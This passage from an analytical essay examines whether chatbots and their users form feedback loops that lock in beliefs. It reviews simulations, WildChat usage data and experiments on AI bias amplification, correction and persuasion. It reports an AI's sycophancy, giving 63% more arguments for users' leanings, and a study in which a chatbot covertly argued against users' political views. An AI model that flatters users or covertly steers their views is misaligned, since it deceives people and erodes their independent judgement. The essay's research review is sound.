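The committee still learns the truth if attention to others fades slowly enough. Oukaci and colleagues prove that the fading is slow enough if attention in period t, multiplied by t, grows without limit. Attention that shrinks like 1/√t meets this condition. In the committee example it shrinks like 1/t^0.3, so by the tenth period each member gives 57% of the weight to their own belief. The researchers simulated four versions of the committee, with 300 runs each, and in all four the average belief in the right answer moved towards certainty.

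Suppose an engineer listens to one economist, but gives his log-odds a weight of 1/t³ in period t. His evidence that the project is affordable grows by about half a bit per period. She adopts his view completely in the first period, then gives it a weight of one-eighth in the second and one twenty-seventh in the third. Although he becomes practically certain, she ends up only about 62% sure that the project is viable. Her belief locks in because her trust in him falls close to zero before he has much evidence.

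This also hurts the colleagues who rely on her for news of what the economists think, because they will no longer get it.

A fall in trust solved the pilots' problem, but only because each pilot was measuring what they all wanted to know. The engineer has no measurements of cost to fall back on, and a user who stops consulting an AI about something they can't observe for themselves has no measurements of it either.

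## What simulations and usage data show

The pilots' beliefs freeze because of the equations, which don't show whether real people and chatbots form such a loop. Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of one by running a simulation in which a language model played all the people and by analysing a year of conversations from a ChatGPT site. Other researchers have tested how AI advice changes people's judgements, with mixed results.

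### A hundred agents and one authority

In the simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 agents and the "authority" they consulted. The agents held opinions on four posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. The posts were about American public debate since Donald Trump's election, population decline, the Citizens United ruling on campaign spending, and whether Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis.

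Each agent stated its opinion in fewer than ten words. In each of 200 rounds, it consulted the authority and then restated its opinion. The authority had no information except the agents' opinions, but the prompt described it to the agents as an expert and set how much each agent trusted it. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored every opinion from 0 to 1 based on where it fell between two opposite stances.

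On all four topics, the opinions clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the agents started in two camps with an average of about 0.5 and finished close together at around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that the pattern held across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The published transcripts include a clear case of double counting, though the authority didn't cause it. One agent believed that Ginsburg's decision was "a selfish choice". The authority answered that the decision was a complex balance of duty and resilience. But the next prompt presented the agent's own sentence as the authority's belief, perhaps because of a formatting error in the answer. The agent treated this as "the authority's confirmation" and concluded more broadly that she had failed her ideals.

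Another transcript looks less like the formal model. An agent believed that Ginsburg's pride had ruined her legacy, and the authority told it that staying on showed resilience and dedication. The agent changed sides after that one reply, even though its prompt gave it only "slightly elevated" trust in the authority. A pilot with their own readings would have moved only part of the way, but the agents have no readings, only a sentence stating their belief, which they can replace.

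The simulation's main limit as a test of lock-in is that it introduced no new evidence. The runs show opinions converging, but they can't show whether those opinions would have resisted evidence. Qiu and colleagues say that future simulations should introduce new evidence.

### The loop or the model's own habits

The loop alone doesn't explain why the opinions went to the extremes. In the formal model, a frozen belief is a weighted average of everyone's evidence. If the authority trusts 100 people equally and adds nothing of its own, people whose opinions average 0.5 should end up agreeing on 0.5, however much they trust it. The Ginsburg run moved to 0.9, so something else must have contributed.

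The instructions may partly explain this result. The prompt told agents not to call the issue complex and to take an unambiguous stance, so an agent whose view had drifted to the middle had to pick a side. It also told the authority to choose one of the existing opinions instead of blending them, which could favour whichever opinion was already common.

The model's own opinions may be another part. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents argue for five rounds about 12 topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. They then split each change of opinion into several parts. The two most important are

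change = α × (the other agent's opinion − own opinion) + β × (the model's default − own opinion)

where the default is an opinion that the model falls back on whatever role it is playing. Suppose two agents start at −1 and +1 on a scale from −2 to 2, the default is 1.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. After one round, the first agent is at 0.1 and the second at 0.5. The conversation moved them towards each other by equal amounts, which leaves their average where it was. The average still rose from 0 to 0.3, and all of that came from the default.

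In all six models that Brockers and colleagues tested, the pull towards the default, meaning the answer a model gives when nobody has assigned it a view, explained more of the changes in opinion than any other single factor. Opinions usually settled within a round or two, often close to that default. The two most capable models, GPT-4o-mini and a version of Grok 4.1, were partial exceptions. The other agent's influence tended to be stronger in them, though partly because their opinions moved so little overall.

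GPT-4.1-Nano was not among the six, so nobody knows how much of the Ginsburg result came from its default. Researchers could test this by mirroring the starting opinions, so that every critic of Ginsburg became a defender and the reverse. Mirrored runs should tend to finish at the opposite end if the loop were amplifying early luck, but would finish at the same end if the default determined the outcome. A run in which agents reconsidered their opinions without consulting anyone would also help, but Qiu and colleagues don't report one. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) adds that researchers have to repeat the same procedure with different models to attribute a result to the language model instead of the set-up.

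Even a perfectly controlled simulation would only show how language models behave, and they are poor stand-ins for people here. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) cites a benchmark of human discussions on more than a hundred topics. Groups of role-playing models converged more on it than the human groups did. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites work in which agents told to argue for a perspective drifted towards the model's own biases. The closest comparison may be *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), because it used messages from the same Reddit forum. It recorded how 391 people changed their minds on three topics after reading a few of these messages, and the models struggled to reproduce the changes.

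The simulation shows that a language model can mistake its own opinion for an expert's confirmation, but it is weak evidence about what a human population would come to believe.

### A year of ChatGPT conversations

WildChat is a collection of conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. The version Qiu and colleagues used has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over 12 months. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is a record of early chatbots and their users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has since grown to 1 billion weekly users.

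Because the data contain messages rather than beliefs, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of things people wrote about. A language model extracted more than 5 million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad subjects near the root. The main analysis kept only the concepts the paper calls value-laden, the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

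To measure diversity, pick two concepts at random from people's messages and find the smallest branch of the tree that holds both. Let the share be the fraction of the whole tree that lies in that branch. Then

diversity = 1 − log(average of 1/share) / log(number of concepts in the tree)

Diversity is 1 when every pair of concepts is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both. It is 0.5 when the tree has a million concepts and every pair falls within a branch of a thousand, and 0 when everyone mentions the same concept.

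Because the formula averages 1/share, close pairs affect the result far more than distant ones. Suppose one concept makes up a tenth of all mentions in that tree and everything else is completely unrelated. Only one pair in a hundred then consists of the same concept twice, but diversity falls from 1 to 0.33. A rise in the popularity of one kind of request could therefore change the measure a lot. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that mostly looked like automated use, which should remove the worst cases.

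Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The diversity of all concepts fell in both groups. The researchers suggest that users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but concede that this wouldn't explain the large difference in value-laden concepts.

### Bends in the curve

A trend over a year could have many causes, so Qiu and colleagues also looked at the days when the site switched to a new version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which tests whether the slope of a curve changes abruptly at a known date. The news, the seasons and the mix of users tend to change gradually, so an abrupt change in slope on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it.

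A downward kink can occur while diversity is still rising, for example if it had been rising by two points a month and rose by one point a month after the switch. The paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops", which is a stronger claim than this test can establish.

On the main measure, all three version changes with enough data had significant downward kinks. But for one of them, the switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, only two of six measures showed a significant downward kink, and one showed an upward kink.

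The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users and used six measures to test whether each person's diversity was lower after more version changes, allowing for time, language and other differences.

| Measure of diversity | Estimated effect of a version change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the tree, all concepts | down | 0.50 |
| Position in the tree, automated use removed | down | 0.35 |
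| Position in the tree, value-laden concepts | down | 0.07 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden concepts | down | 0.98 |
| Spread across topics, value-laden concepts | down | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations, value-laden concepts | down | 0.030 |

All six estimates are negative and two are significant. The measures overlap and use many of the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Neither significant result would survive the simplest correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. Both also come from measures that Qiu and colleagues consider secondary because those measures ignore how closely topics are related. The researchers call their support for the hypothesis moderate, which seems generous for this part of it.

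Following individuals matters because a population can change even if its members don't. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed a larger release of WildChat along with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Individual users' habits tended to persist, while the population drifted towards the behaviour of its most active users. WildChat and Copilot users also differed greatly, and according to the paper, results from WildChat may not hold for the average person.

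### Topics are not beliefs

Even if the kinks are real and the new versions caused them, the lock-in hypothesis also requires that a new version narrowed people's interests because it had learned from people's opinions. A version that refused more political questions, or was suddenly good at one popular task, could produce the same kink. Comparing updates that included new conversation data with updates that didn't would help, but outsiders rarely know which updates included it.

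The diversity measure also doesn't measure lock-in as the formal model defines it, which is an estimate that stops moving towards the truth. WildChat contains no such estimates and no true value to compare them with. If everyone who discussed religion with a chatbot started asking about the same scripture, diversity would fall, even if believers and atheists disagreed as much as ever. Diversity could also stay high in a population that was certain of one false claim about vaccines, because its members might ask about thousands of other things.

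Qiu and colleagues also did not estimate the two trust weights. To estimate λ2, researchers would need to know what people believed before and after a reply, as in the experiments that measured how much weight people give an AI verdict. To estimate λ1, they would need to know how far a model's answers move when its users' opinions change. Developers could measure this, but the published data don't include it. Mehta and colleagues found influence in both directions in chat logs, which come closer to the data needed but cover only what happens within conversations, not what a model learns in training. Without the weights, researchers can't determine whether ChatGPT's users were above or below the threshold.

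Qiu and colleagues propose two better tests. AI companies could randomize what users get over long periods, and outside researchers could build a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for only some people.

### An AI that exaggerates what people taught it

Laboratory experiments have come closer to a complete loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on those 5,000 answers then classified 65% of new sets as sad.

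The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, its own bias was 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time. A network that can't predict individual answers does best by always giving the more common one.

A new group of 50 people then judged faces, saw the network's answer after each judgement and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's became more biased during the session, from 51% "sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the sixth. Other groups saw answers from people instead, or saw people's answers labelled as the network's, or the reverse.

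| Source of the answers | What participants believed the source was | Rise in "sad" answers over their own baseline (percentage points) | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 0.84 |
| AI | a person | 3.9 | 0.49 |
| people | AI | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| people | a person | 0.9 (not significant) | 0.10 |

The AI's more consistent bias and the label "AI" both had an effect, but the label had more effect on how often people changed their answers when contradicted. When the contradicting answer came from a human, people changed theirs 11% of the time if they knew its source and 32% of the time if they thought it came from an AI.

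One pass through this loop roughly doubled the bias, from 3 points in the people who trained the network to 6 in the people who learned from it. Glickman and Sharot didn't train another network on the second group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have kept growing. The mechanism also differs from the pilots' loop, where the pilots go wrong by counting the same readings many times. Here the network turned a slight majority into a large one and passed it on to the people who learned from it.

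In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. After working with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points, they overestimated by 2.7 points on their own, compared with 0.6 beforehand. In a follow-up in which 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, the effect was larger (5 points) and grew over time. But an accurate algorithm improved people's estimates, cutting their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's, although both influenced them equally.

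Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. They asked it for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results were white men. After people had seen some of these pictures, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns didn't change significantly. The study doesn't establish how long any of these effects last.

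### When AI advice corrects a false belief

AI advice can also correct errors. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked 2,193 American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A GPT model then argued against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked.

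| What the participant got | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| *First experiment (GPT-4)* | |
| standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| participant warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| *Second experiment (GPT-5.2)* | |
| standard conversation | 14.6 |
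| one tailored message | 11.8 |
| conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Most of the effect came from evidence. Leaving evidence out was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, though the first experiment could detect only large differences. Trust in AI helped a little, with each extra point on a seven-point trust scale adding about 2 points to the fall in confidence, but confidence fell by almost 11 points even among people with low trust. People whose friends and family shared the belief also became less sure of it.

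These believers could still respond to evidence, so in that sense they were not locked in. Many of them still believed the theory afterwards, though. In the second experiment, belief averaged 66 out of 100 after the standard conversation, and 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory now leaned against it. The researchers had also instructed the model to argue against the theory. A chatbot that had picked up a popular myth from its users would have no such instruction, and might also lack the facts to rebut it.

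Corrections can also fade. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on real photographs with false captions. A chatbot that asked guiding questions made people slightly better at telling true posts from false ones (by 0.1 standard deviations). A week later, working without help, they had no advantage over people who had never used it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) likewise found that such conversations corrected particular beliefs but built no lasting skill. It cites older research on the "continued influence effect", in which people keep reasoning from a retracted claim unless they get another explanation to replace it.

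In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), some participants became more committed to their position after a chatbot gave them only factual information, framed around values that conflicted with that position. This may not contradict Costello and colleagues, whose model answered people's reasons for believing something instead of appealing to different values.

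### Flattering advice that still brings people together

Sycophancy should make corrections rarer, and most researchers expect it to push people's views further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, forecasting share prices and giving money away. Participants first said which option they leaned toward. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and everybody made a final choice.

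The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller with the chatbot than without it. Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. When the researchers made the chatbot much more sycophantic, people converged less, but they still didn't end up further apart than people who had no chatbot.

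Their explanation is that people expect some flattery and allow for it, much like the warned user in the model of delusional spirals, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments they receive. Frequent AI users converged more than others, which is consistent with this explanation. In the number puzzle of Batista and Griffiths, by contrast, an ordinary chatbot made people surer of wrong guesses. Its examples confirmed what they already thought, so they had much less to learn from.

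Convergence can be bad news, though. Qiu and colleagues take it as an early sign of lock-in, and people who all consult the same mistaken adviser will also converge. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people also became more accurate on questions with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of that convergence was towards the truth. On matters of taste or morality, nobody can check whether people are converging on the truth.

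Kovach and colleagues provide further evidence that agreement doesn't always make people more confident. In 60,252 judgements of people's ages, participants who were already almost certain hardly changed their confidence when an AI agreed with them. A runaway loop needs agreement to keep making people surer. But these were quick judgements of strangers' photographs, where people have little reason to defend their first impression.

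### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and the researchers chose the subject. Velez and Nikolovski (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion had little effect on people's political views.

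One likely reason is that people seldom talk to chatbots about economic policy. A trust weight measured in a laboratory, where everyone has to read the advice, may therefore be much too high for everyday life. In the pilots' model, the feedback loop runs more slowly when people consult the AI less often.

The result is less reassuring for beliefs that people do bring to a chatbot every day, such as worries about their health or relationships. The hidden arguments also went against people's existing views, whereas a chatbot in a feedback loop would mostly repeat those views.
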